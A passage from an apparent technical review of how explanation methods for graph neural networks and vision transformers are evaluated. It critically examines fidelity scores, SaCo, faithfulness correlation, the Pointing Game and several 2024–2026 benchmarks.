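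Even without distribution shift, Fidelity− can rank an explanation that changes the prediction above one that reproduces it exactly, if lower is always better. In the earlier example with three neighbours, GNNExplainer's mask raised the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.89, so its Fidelity− is −0.14. An explanation that reproduced the prediction exactly would score 0. Fidelity− also gives good scores to explanations that leave out most of what the model used, such as the single black edge in the earlier star graph.

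Distribution shift makes both scores harder to interpret. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where the accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is an NO₂ group with only two edges. To compute Fidelity−, we give the model only those two edges, but it was never trained on a molecule that small. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for the full molecule and 0.5 for the fragment. The Fidelity− of 0.4 could mean that the model needs other atoms, or only that it can't handle three-atom graphs.

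Few researchers have corrected for distribution shift. In a table of evaluation criteria, Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measure how well an explanation preserves a prediction, and mark 14 as ignoring it. They also warn against comparing fidelity scores between models, because models can have different output scales and decision boundaries.

### Removing only some of the edges

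Zheng and colleagues repair the scores by removing fewer edges at a time. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random selection that includes each edge of a set with probability $\alpha$. The robust versions are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

The first score removes a random fraction $\alpha_1$ of the explanation. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random fraction $\alpha_2$ of the rest of the graph. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original scores. With $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, a molecule with 30 edges and a two-edge explanation keeps about 27 edges on average instead of two, so it looks much more like the training data.

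Robust Fidelity+ gives a weaker signal. Suppose the predicted probability falls by 0.8 whenever either edge of the nitro group is missing. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, at least one of the two edges is missing in 19 per cent of the samples, so the correct explanation scores about 0.15 instead of 0.8. If the prediction changes only when both edges are missing, the score is 0.008. Larger explanations lose more edges per sample, so explanations of different sizes remain hard to compare. A molecule with one random bond missing may also be as impossible as a fragment, even if it is closer to the data.

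Zheng and colleagues prove that their robust scores resist distribution shift in a wide range of settings. On synthetic and real datasets, they report that these scores agree better than the original ones with "gold standard" scores, which compare each explanation with a known correct answer. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the known answer describes the model.

### Retraining before scoring

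Another fix is to let the model adapt to incomplete inputs. *GInX-Eval* removes a share of the edges that an explainer ranks highest, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced graphs, and measures its accuracy again. If accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, the removed edges carried information that the model couldn't get from the rest of the graph. The GInX score measures this drop in accuracy, and a second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the explainer ranked the edges correctly.

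GInX-Eval found that many popular explainers, including gradient-based ones, did no better than a random choice of edges. Its results were consistent across datasets and agreed with human evaluation. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people judge whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the model. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, a correct explanation gives the highest rank to the one the model uses. But after we remove that feature, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the other, so accuracy recovers and the correct explanation gets a poor score. GInX-Eval measures whether the removed edges held information that was unavailable elsewhere in the graph, so a bad score doesn't prove that the original model ignored those edges.

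The pattern of removal can also reveal the label, as Covert and colleagues suspected in their retraining test on images. For example, a dog-shaped hole could reveal that an image showed a dog, and a gap in a molecular graph could reveal that a ring of atoms used to be there. Zheng and colleagues object that evaluators often can't retrain the model because they have access only to its outputs.

Image researchers faced these questions earlier. Poolpol and colleagues recount that in a 2019 benchmark, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each attribution method rated most important, retrained the model, and found that several methods performed close to random. Later researchers showed that filling in the removed pixels with a fixed value had confounded such tests, and used more realistic fillings instead.

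### When the planted answer is not the model's

With synthetic datasets, researchers can test an explainer without removing parts of the input, but the test doesn't show whether the model uses the pattern the explainer is meant to find. They plant a pattern that determines the label, then check whether the explainer highlights it. In one common dataset, the pattern is either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a five-node ring. A GNN can classify these graphs perfectly by recognising part of the house and predicting "ring" whenever that part is missing. An explainer that highlights the ring then gets full marks, even though the model doesn't use the ring as evidence.

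Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that a model may solve the task using something other than the planted pattern, so disagreement with that pattern doesn't show that the explainer failed. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the trained model may be a weak predictor with an entirely different rationale, and that in some datasets a trivial baseline, such as picking a random node or edge, can recover the planted pattern.

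Even a model that responds to the planted pattern may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) tested smaller pieces of the house and found that the square and the triangle also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. The paper proposes using the most compact pattern that gives a particular GNN a confident, correct prediction as the ground truth. This ties the ground truth to the model, but it has the same weakness as Fidelity−, because the smallest sufficient pattern may leave out parts the model used. Testing a small pattern by itself also reintroduces distribution shift.

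Two results proved by Zheng and colleagues partly justify the use of planted answers. The first is that if a classifier is accurate and a small subgraph almost determines its output, a small subgraph also almost determines the true label. The second is a converse for two-class tasks with little unavoidable error. Both results assume that an explanation for one graph is also the explanation for every other graph that contains it. This assumption fails if, for example, a larger molecule has a second nitro group and its explanation includes both. A subgraph can also determine the output without being the part that the model used, as the single black edge did.

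There is also empirical evidence that faithfulness scores can tell good explanations from bad ones. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations by how often removing them changed the predicted class and how often keeping only them preserved it. On three datasets with ground-truth explanations, ranking explainers by these scores correlated strongly with ranking them by ground truth. The paper concludes that such scores can stand in for ground truth where none exists. This is reasonable for similar tasks, but all three datasets have small, distinct patterns, and the correlation may not hold when evidence is redundant or spread across a graph.

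### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose judging explanations by using them to train a new model. They argue that if an explanation identifies the real causes of a label, a model that relies on those causes should do better on unfamiliar data.

They first divide a dataset into four groups by some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary GNN on one group. An explainer produces scores for that GNN, and the researchers extract the connected pattern that appears most often among the highly ranked nodes. They then train a second GNN with a penalty on its gradients for all nodes outside the pattern, which discourages it from using them. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement on the other groups:

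$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

If balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.77, for example, EGS is 10 per cent.

The experiments trained 11,200 models, covering two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four kinds of GNN and eight explainers. To test their premise, Zhang and colleagues guided graph attention networks with the known correct patterns, and EGS was positive in all 32 reported cases, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. On the mutagenicity data, most explainers also gave positive scores, though these were well below the scores for the correct patterns. However, guiding another type of GNN with the correct patterns made it worse in two of the four cases on one molecular dataset.

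The positive scores are probably too high because, for each case, Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the remaining groups. If guidance had no effect and three independent results varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the three would still average about 1.7 points. Several of the 32 scores are smaller than that.

On a dataset where the label depends on triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the extraction step, which often returned a simple path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had nothing to apply to. Because the zeros came from this step, they are weak evidence about the explainers themselves.

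EGS also measures something different from faithfulness. Suppose a GNN predicts toxicity from a harmless fragment that is common among the toxic molecules in its training data. A faithful explanation highlights the fragment, but it gets a negative score because training a second model to focus on the fragment would hurt generalisation. An explainer that ignored the GNN and highlighted the group that causes toxicity would score higher. That ranking may suit a chemist who wants to discover causes, which is the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind, but someone auditing the GNN needs the faithful explanation ranked first.

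### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, the closest equivalents of fidelity are the deletion and insertion scores from earlier sections. Each is the area under a curve of the model's confidence as patches are removed or restored in order of importance. Because removal is cumulative, most of the curve comes from images that look nothing like the training data.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the removal method affects deletion scores for their breast MRI model. They removed patches from 116 test scans by replacing them with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan, or by blocking attention to them. The table shows the deletion scores, where lower is better.

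| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the test can't distinguish any of these methods from a random order. All four scores are close to one third, the average a three-class model would give across the classes if its output no longer depended on the scan. The black value was also far outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so a few patches may have been enough to make the model fail.

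Poolpol and colleagues write that explanations generally perform similarly to random masking under fixed-intensity replacement. Their results support this for black replacement but mostly not for white, where Grad-CAM clearly outperforms random masking. They prefer blocking attention because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods better. But a biased test can also separate methods, so greater separation doesn't prove that a test is valid.

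The comparison also depends on how much of the curve is counted. With attention blocked, gradient-weighted rollout did better than Grad-CAM over the first 30 per cent of removals (0.110 compared with 0.117), although they tied over the whole curve. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. The model was only 57 per cent accurate. The test is still valid, because an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too, but a more accurate model might respond differently to missing patches.

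### SaCo

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) objects to cumulative removal because it tests the least important pixels only after all the others have been removed. In one example, removing the top 30 per cent of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, and further removals changed little. This happened with a random map and with two real explanations, so all three got high scores.

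Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), divides the pixels into $K$ equal groups by rank. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour, restores it, and moves on to the next. For every pair of groups, it then checks whether the one with more attribution also caused the larger drop in confidence:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

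Here $s_i$ is the total attribution in group $i$, with the groups in descending order, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the pair is in the right order and −1 if it isn't. Suppose three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is in the right order with both others, which adds 3 and 5, but the second and third are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. The result is 6/10, or 0.6. A perfect order gives 1, and random attribution gives 0 on average.

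Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ImageNet with three vision transformers. With ten groups, all ten methods scored above zero, but LRP scored only 0.012 and Conservative LRP, the constant-attention method of Ali and colleagues, only 0.016. With 20 groups, Conservative LRP fell to −0.020. The other eight methods scored between 0.11 and 0.46, clearly beating random attribution. The older cumulative scores often rated random maps as highly as real explanations. They also gave conflicting rankings. Integrated gradients came first on three of them and last on a fourth, which removes the least important pixels first.

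SaCo detects random maps better than the older scores do, but that alone doesn't make it a measure of faithfulness. It correlated only weakly with those scores (0.18 to 0.22). Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that SaCo measures something the others don't, but a flawed score could also correlate weakly with them. SaCo removes one group at a time, which reduces distribution shift but doesn't eliminate it, because scattered patches of average colour are still unusual. This approach also handles redundancy badly. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the prediction, removing each separately may have little effect, even if the model uses both.

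The number of groups can also change the ranking. With five groups, a method called Partial LRP scored 0.463 and another, ATTCAT, scored 0.318. With 20 groups, Partial LRP dropped to 0.228 while ATTCAT rose to 0.362.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation uses many small random removals. For each random set of pixels $S$, we add up their attributions and measure how far the output falls when we replace them. The score is the correlation between the two across all the sets:

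$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

In their benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, Nishankar and colleagues found that this score was almost useless for telling the methods apart. Average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. A statistical test found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57).

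The settings explain much of this. Each run changed 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, so the output may barely have changed. Each image also had only 20 runs, and the correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The spread between images is therefore what chance would produce. Nishankar and colleagues reduced the runs from the software's default of 100 to save computing time, and they limit their conclusion to these settings.

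Random variation from image to image doesn't explain the averages, though. With 1,000 independent images, chance should usually keep an average within about 0.015 of zero, but more than half of the reported averages lie outside that range. Either there are small real effects that differ from network to network, or the images share some source of error. The benchmark used only one random seed, so we can't tell which from its results.

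Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values could weaken the correlation. Suppose a linear model has four parts that contribute 2, 1, −1 and −2. Removing each in turn lowers the output by those amounts, so the correct attributions have a correlation of 1. Their absolute values are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which have a correlation of 0, the value expected from random attributions.

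Taking absolute values can't fully explain the near-zero averages, because Grad-CAM and RISE produce no negative scores and their averages also stayed between −0.054 and 0.042. The benchmark doesn't show whether taking absolute values explains the results for signed methods such as integrated gradients. Repeating the test with the signs intact and more pixels per run would answer that.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues also found that faithfulness correlation was noise. They attributed this to the robustness of modern vision transformers, whose predictions often stay the same when an important region is masked. The two papers share a lead author and evaluation software, so this isn't independent confirmation. Robustness also doesn't explain the near-zero scores on ResNet-50, whose predictions changed quickly in Jain and colleagues' masking experiments.

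A related score in the benchmark, faithfulness estimate, is computed by removing 448 pixels at a time, and it separated the methods somewhat better. But Grad-CAM's score was positive on ResNet-50 (0.229) and negative on MaxViT-S (−0.093). The differences between methods also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), a result Nishankar and colleagues treat as inconclusive.

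### The Pointing Game

The Pointing Game tests a map without removing any of the input. A map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. In the benchmark, the boxes covered 59 per cent of the image on average and a randomly placed point scored about 0.61, so a score of 0.64 is barely better than chance. Nishankar and colleagues report in *HiLRP* that a fixed blob, the same for every image, nearly reaches the maximum score on datasets of large, centred objects.

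A stricter version of the Pointing Game measures the share of total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. A uniform or random map scores 0.18. On three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game score, it scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the stricter version, so 40% to 49% of the attribution lay outside the object.

After their null result for faithfulness correlation, Nishankar and colleagues recommend relying more on localisation, causal benchmarks and approximations of Shapley values. But localisation measures plausibility, even when the outline is precise, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

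## How well do graph explanations do in tests?

Researchers have compared graph explainers by removing parts of the input and by checking explanations against known answers. GraphXAI, the benchmark from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, generates synthetic graphs with known explanations, and BAGEL also needs reference explanations for some of its scores. GraphFramEx instead uses real graphs and the characterisation score, which combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. *GNNX-Bench* (Kosan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on explainers that perturb the graph, studying how stable they are and how much they depend on the GNN's architecture.

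Nerini and colleagues' main result, from their July 2026 benchmark, is that simple gradient methods reflect a model's behaviour well. They cite GraphXAI and GraphFramEx as earlier evidence for this. Their own benchmark covers a wider range of tasks and needs no planted answers.

### Eight explainers on ten tasks

The benchmark uses five datasets: citations between papers (Cora), GitHub developers who follow each other, a synthetic graph with planted house-shaped subgraphs (BA-Shapes), films that share reviewers (MovieLens), and a random synthetic graph. Each dataset provides one task about nodes and one about edges, for ten tasks in total. The researchers trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT for each task and explained 100 predictions per task. They ran the explainers many times, producing about two million explanations.

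Their main score, pertinence, compares an explanation's ranking of edges or features with random orders. For edges, they delete from the highest-ranked to the lowest until the prediction changes or they have made 100 deletions. They then delete edges in random order and count the share of steps at which the explanation's order had lowered the output further. The final score is the average share over 30 to 100 random orders. For features, they follow the same procedure but replace each value with one from a typical example of another class.

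Nerini and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as chance level, but ties count as failures. Suppose four deletions in the explanation's order lower the predicted probability to 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, while a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The explanation is better at two steps and tied at the other two, yet it scores only 0.5. When ties are common, a random explanation scores below 0.5, so a score slightly under 0.5 doesn't show that an explainer is worse than random.

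The table shows pertinence for the classification tasks. Saliency is the plain gradient, while guided backpropagation and deconvolution suppress negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

| Method | Nodes: features | Nodes: edges | Edges: features | Edges: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Input×gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
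| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

(In the column headings, the first word is what the model classifies and the second is what the explanation scores.)

Only input×gradient and integrated gradients do well in every column. GNNExplainer does nearly as well on features for node predictions, but its edge scores are barely above 0.5, even though it is best known for finding important edges. The gap is wider in node regression, where the two leading methods scored 1.00 on edges and GNNExplainer scored 0.48.

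Gradient methods don't all do equally well. Input×gradient scores 0.86 and saliency scores 0.68, though the two should rank edges identically, because an existing edge has a weight of 1 and multiplying its gradient by 1 changes nothing. The scores probably differ because saliency usually takes the absolute value of the gradient. This ranks an edge that counts strongly against the prediction near the top, and deleting that edge raises the output instead of lowering it.

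GraphMask's low scores in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark may come from a version optimised separately for each graph, rather than the shared network that Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed. GraphMask took between 3 and 12 seconds per explanation on average in the benchmark, which suggests that it was optimised afresh each time. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' star-graph test, the shared network did far better than the separately optimised version. Nerini and colleagues' advice to avoid GraphMask may therefore apply only to the latter.

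The benchmark also measured how many deletions it took to change the prediction. For edges in node classification, the average was 37 with integrated gradients, 38 with input×gradient, 43 with GNNExplainer and 61 with GraphMask. These averages include predictions that still hadn't changed when the researchers reached the limit on deletions. Even the best explainer therefore rarely narrowed a prediction down to a few edges that a person could inspect.

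Six of the eight explainers gave identical results on repeated runs, so they had a perfect stability score of 1.00. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99, and GraphMask's edge scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. Nerini and colleagues consider 0.80 acceptable, but even two unrelated masks with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65. These scores also don't measure stability across similar inputs. Small changes to a graph can change the explanation considerably even when the prediction stays the same.

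These results have several limits. Nerini and colleagues required each explainer to score both features and edges, work on every task, and have an open-source licence. These requirements excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, so GNNExplainer and GraphMask were the only methods tested that were designed for graphs. The models had only two layers, and none of the tasks involved classifying whole graphs. The code is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily rerun the benchmark. Practitioners are advised to use input×gradient by default, which took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation, and then check it on 50 to 100 predictions from their own data.

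### The same explainer on eight kinds of model

Nerini and colleagues compared different explainers, whereas *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same explainer to different models. Its benchmark mostly tests how graph models cope with noise and unfamiliar data, but one part tests explanations for eight models. Three (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) learn each task from labelled data alone. Two (BGRL and GraphMAE) first train without labels, and the other three (GFT, GIT and UniGraph2) are "foundation models" meant to transfer between different graphs.

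The researchers scored the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ by adding up the sizes of two feature gradients:

$$S_{uv} = \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\right\| + \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\right\|$$

They call this edge saliency, but it differs from the edge gradient described earlier because it doesn't include the edge's own weight. An edge between two influential nodes gets a high score even if the message along it makes no difference. The score also can't be negative.

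For each prediction, the lift was the characterisation score of the top 10 per cent of edges within two steps of the node, minus the score of a random selection of the same size, multiplied by 100. Averaged over eight datasets, the lift was 31.3 for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT. The other five models averaged 14 or less.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, all eight models produced edge saliency that beat random edges on average, though by very different amounts. In some cases the lead was smaller than the variation between training seeds. On CiteSeer, a citation dataset, UniGraph2's lift was 2.7 with a standard deviation of 3.4, and GFT's was 19.5 with a standard deviation of 23.9. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of the models beats random edges consistently, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

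A low lift doesn't always mean the explanation is bad. On Tolokers, a dataset for predicting which users of a web platform are banned, GAT's lift was only 0.2. But removing the top-ranked edges lowered the predicted probability by just 0.1 percentage points, and keeping only those edges hardly changed it. GAT's confidence barely depended on the edges, so no ranking could have scored well. The comparison between models therefore reflects both the quality of the explanations and how much each model uses the graph.

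Random edges are also a weak baseline. In a two-layer network, the features of a node and its direct neighbours usually affect the prediction most, but many of the edges within two steps don't touch the node. A rule that picked the nearest edges would probably beat a random selection without using the model. Edge pertinence has the same weakness, because Nerini and colleagues also draw their random orders from the whole computation graph. Neither study reports a comparison with nearest-first order, which would show how much the explainers add.

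### Molecules

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on molecules from two datasets, Tox21 (toxicity) and ChemHIV (activity against HIV). They ranked atoms by the size of their gradients, removed the top 20 per cent along with their bonds, and again compared the result with removing atoms at random.

| Model | Lift on Tox21 | Lift on ChemHIV |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.9 | 2.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 57.0 | 2.4 |
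| GIT | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| GAT | 48.5 | 9.7 |
| GFT | 45.4 | 16.1 |
| GraphMAE | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| BGRL | 37.4 | 33.9 |
| UniGraph2 | 30.9 | 2.7 |

The two models with the highest lifts on ChemHIV were among the three lowest on Tox21, while GCN went from first to seventh. The explainer was the same throughout, so a good result for gradients on one set of molecules doesn't carry over to another, even with the same architecture. These tests also have the same distribution-shift problem as other fidelity scores.

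B-XAIC, a 2025 benchmark by Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, compares explanations directly with known answers for molecular tasks. Nerini and colleagues list it among the benchmarks on which gradient methods did well. As with other planted answers, a match doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Planted signals and disease genes

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) tested four explainers on small graphs where they knew which nodes carried the signal. Each graph had 8 to 12 nodes with one feature each. In the simplest version, the "needle", one node determined the class. The "hub" was a central node and its neighbours, the "pathway" was five connected nodes whose values rose or fell together, and the "cascade" was a chain of five nodes along which the signal grew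 stronger.

All four methods ranked the needle among the top five nodes every time. Saliency ranked it first in every case, GNNExplainer in 90 per cent, and integrated gradients and LRP in 70 per cent. For the larger patterns, the table shows the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell on the signal nodes.

| Method | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
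| LRP | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Saliency | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the pathway and cascade graphs, 5 of the 12 nodes carried the signal, so a map that scored every node equally would get 0.42. Saliency and GNNExplainer did only slightly better.

GNNExplainer's score of 0.50 means that half of its attribution went to background nodes. Higgins and colleagues suggest that it scored low because it looks for a compact part of the graph that is enough for the prediction, and so leaves out other nodes that contribute. But leaving out signal nodes would not by itself lower the score they used. If GNNExplainer had picked only two of the five signal nodes, all its attribution would have fallen on signal nodes and it would have scored 1. One possible cause of the low score is that its mask still had sizeable weights on background nodes after the 100 optimisation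 steps.

The test also favours methods that multiply by the feature's value. Background features varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, so their average size was about 0.24, while the signal values were mostly much larger. The cascade was built from weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. If the signal values matched these weights, they added up to 5, compared with about 1.7 for the seven background nodes. Scoring each node by the size of its feature, without using the network, would then put about 75 per cent of the attribution on the signal nodes, close to the 78 per cent that integrated gradients put there.

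LRP's results also depended on the propagation rule. On the larger patterns, the $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ rules always ranked a signal node first, while two other common rules ($\alpha\beta$ and $z^+$) did so about 60 per cent of the time. A result for "LRP" on graphs therefore means little unless the researchers state the rule.

Higgins and colleagues then trained a GNN to classify 1,222 breast cancer samples by gene activity, using a network of protein interactions. They tested whether attribution was concentrated near TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, four genes with known roles in the disease. With integrated gradients, attribution was 4.4 to 11.2 times as concentrated near these genes as in the background. The ratio was about 2 for saliency, 1.6 to 2.9 for LRP and below 0.3 for GNNExplainer.

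The gradient methods reversed order when the researchers measured how often genes near the four hubs ranked above other genes, with 0.5 as chance. Saliency scored about 0.6 and integrated gradients about 0.3. The high concentration for integrated gradients must therefore come from a few genes with very large scores, while most genes near the hubs ranked low.

The paper's main finding is that attribution is low at the disease gene, highest among its direct neighbours, and lower again further away. For BRCA1, integrated gradients gave average scores of 0 at the gene, 0.047 one step away, 0.022 at two steps and 0.0014 at three. Higgins and colleagues take this to mean that the signal is spread across the gene's neighbourhood.

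The zeros may simply mean that the four genes had missing or zero values in the model's input. Integrated gradients scored all four at 0, which it always does with a zero baseline when a feature's value is 0. LRP also gives such features a score of 0, and it scored BRCA1 at 0. Saliency can be nonzero even when a feature's value is 0, and it gave TP53 and ESR1 clearly positive scores. Checking the input values would show whether the low centre reflects biology or a gap in the data.

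Higgins and colleagues then combine the explainers' rankings into a score for finding other disease genes. They report an improvement on four genes, but they chose the weights that worked best for those same genes, so the result needs testing on others. Agreement with known cancer genes also tests only whether the explanations are plausible.

### Why simple gradients do so well

GNNExplainer uses the network's gradients, and GraphMask uses its internal vectors. This contradicts Nerini and colleagues' explanation for why gradient methods do better, which is that they have direct access to the network's weights while GNNExplainer and GraphMask have to rely on random perturbations.

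The results of He and colleagues offer a better explanation. GNNExplainer's masks don't preserve the size of the edge gradients. If an explainer gives 20 edges nearly the same weight, the order in which they are deleted is unreliable, and pertinence tests that order. GNNExplainer is also trained to find edges that preserve the prediction, while pertinence measures how quickly the prediction changes as edges are deleted.

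The choice of models also favors gradients. In the earlier two-layer linear example, the gradient of each directed edge equalled the effect of deleting it. Real GCNs and GATs are more complicated, but in shallow ones the gradient may still be fairly close to the effect of deletion. In the synthetic regression task, the labels were weighted sums of features from up to two steps away, an ideal case for gradients. Nerini and colleagues didn't test graph classification, where He and colleagues found edge gradients much less reliable.

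Sparse features make the feature test easier as well. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 features that record which words it contains, and most of them are 0. Replacing an absent word's value with the value from another paper usually changes nothing, because the word is usually absent there too. A random order uses most of its steps on absent words. Input×gradient gives every absent word a score of zero, so it would have an advantage over a random order even if it did a poor job of ranking the words that are present.

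These biases probably exaggerate the lead of simple gradients but don't account for all of it. Integrated gradients also found far more of the relevant edges than GNNExplainer did in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' star-graph test, whose score didn't depend on deleting anything. There is therefore a good case for using input×gradient or integrated gradients by default on shallow networks that make predictions about nodes. The case is much weaker for deep networks that classify whole graphs, and none of these studies compares simple gradients with GNN-LRP or SubgraphX on such networks.

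## How well do vision transformer explanations do in tests?

Input×gradient was one of the best explainers on shallow graph networks, but it is poor at locating objects in photographs. In the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it scored 0.64 in the Pointing Game on ViT-B/16, barely better than a random point. However, the graph study measured faithfulness, while the Pointing Game measures plausibility.

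### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues wanted to know whether methods that work well on a CNN also work well on transformers. They applied 13 methods to eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. The methods included SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients.

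In the table, the first number in each cell is the Pointing Game score and the second is the share of total attribution inside the object's outline. The chance levels are 0.61 and 0.18.

| Method | ResNet-50 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
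| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Saliency | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

Grad-CAM is excellent on the CNN and on the original type of vision transformer, but it does worse than picking a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. With the exact outlines, the highest score was Grad-CAM's 0.60 on MaxViT-S. Nishankar and colleagues tested only six gradient and Grad-CAM methods this way. They did not include LIME, RISE, AttnLRP or attention rollout, which could have done better or worse.

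The researchers ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network, then calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks to measure how well the rankings carry over from one network to another. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17.

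The Pointing Game probably makes the rankings look less consistent than they are. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92, so their order depends on very small differences. The exact outlines separate the methods better and show a clearer pattern. Among the four gradient methods in that test, VarGrad came first or tied for first on all eight networks. The rankings of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ varied much more, from well above most gradient methods on some networks to the bottom on EfficientViT-B2.

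VarGrad is still not a safe choice, because it measures how much the gradient fluctuates, not whether a pixel supports the class. It was also very unstable on Swin-B, with an average Max-Sensitivity of 73.5 compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2 (lower is better), although a few images probably account for most of the Swin-B average. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its Pointing Game score was only 0.64. Its maps were nearly flat, so little in them could change.

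Slower methods didn't reliably score higher. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and scored 0.76 in the Pointing Game on ViT-B/16, while Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds and scored 0.93.

Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge other limits besides the single random seed. Their networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may partly explain the differences between architectures. Eight networks are also too few for fine comparisons, because two methods had to differ by more than 5.34 places out of 11 in average rank to count as statistically different. By that standard, the benchmark showed only that SmoothGrad, which ranked best on average, located objects better than saliency and input×gradient.

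### HiLRP and its developers' own comparison

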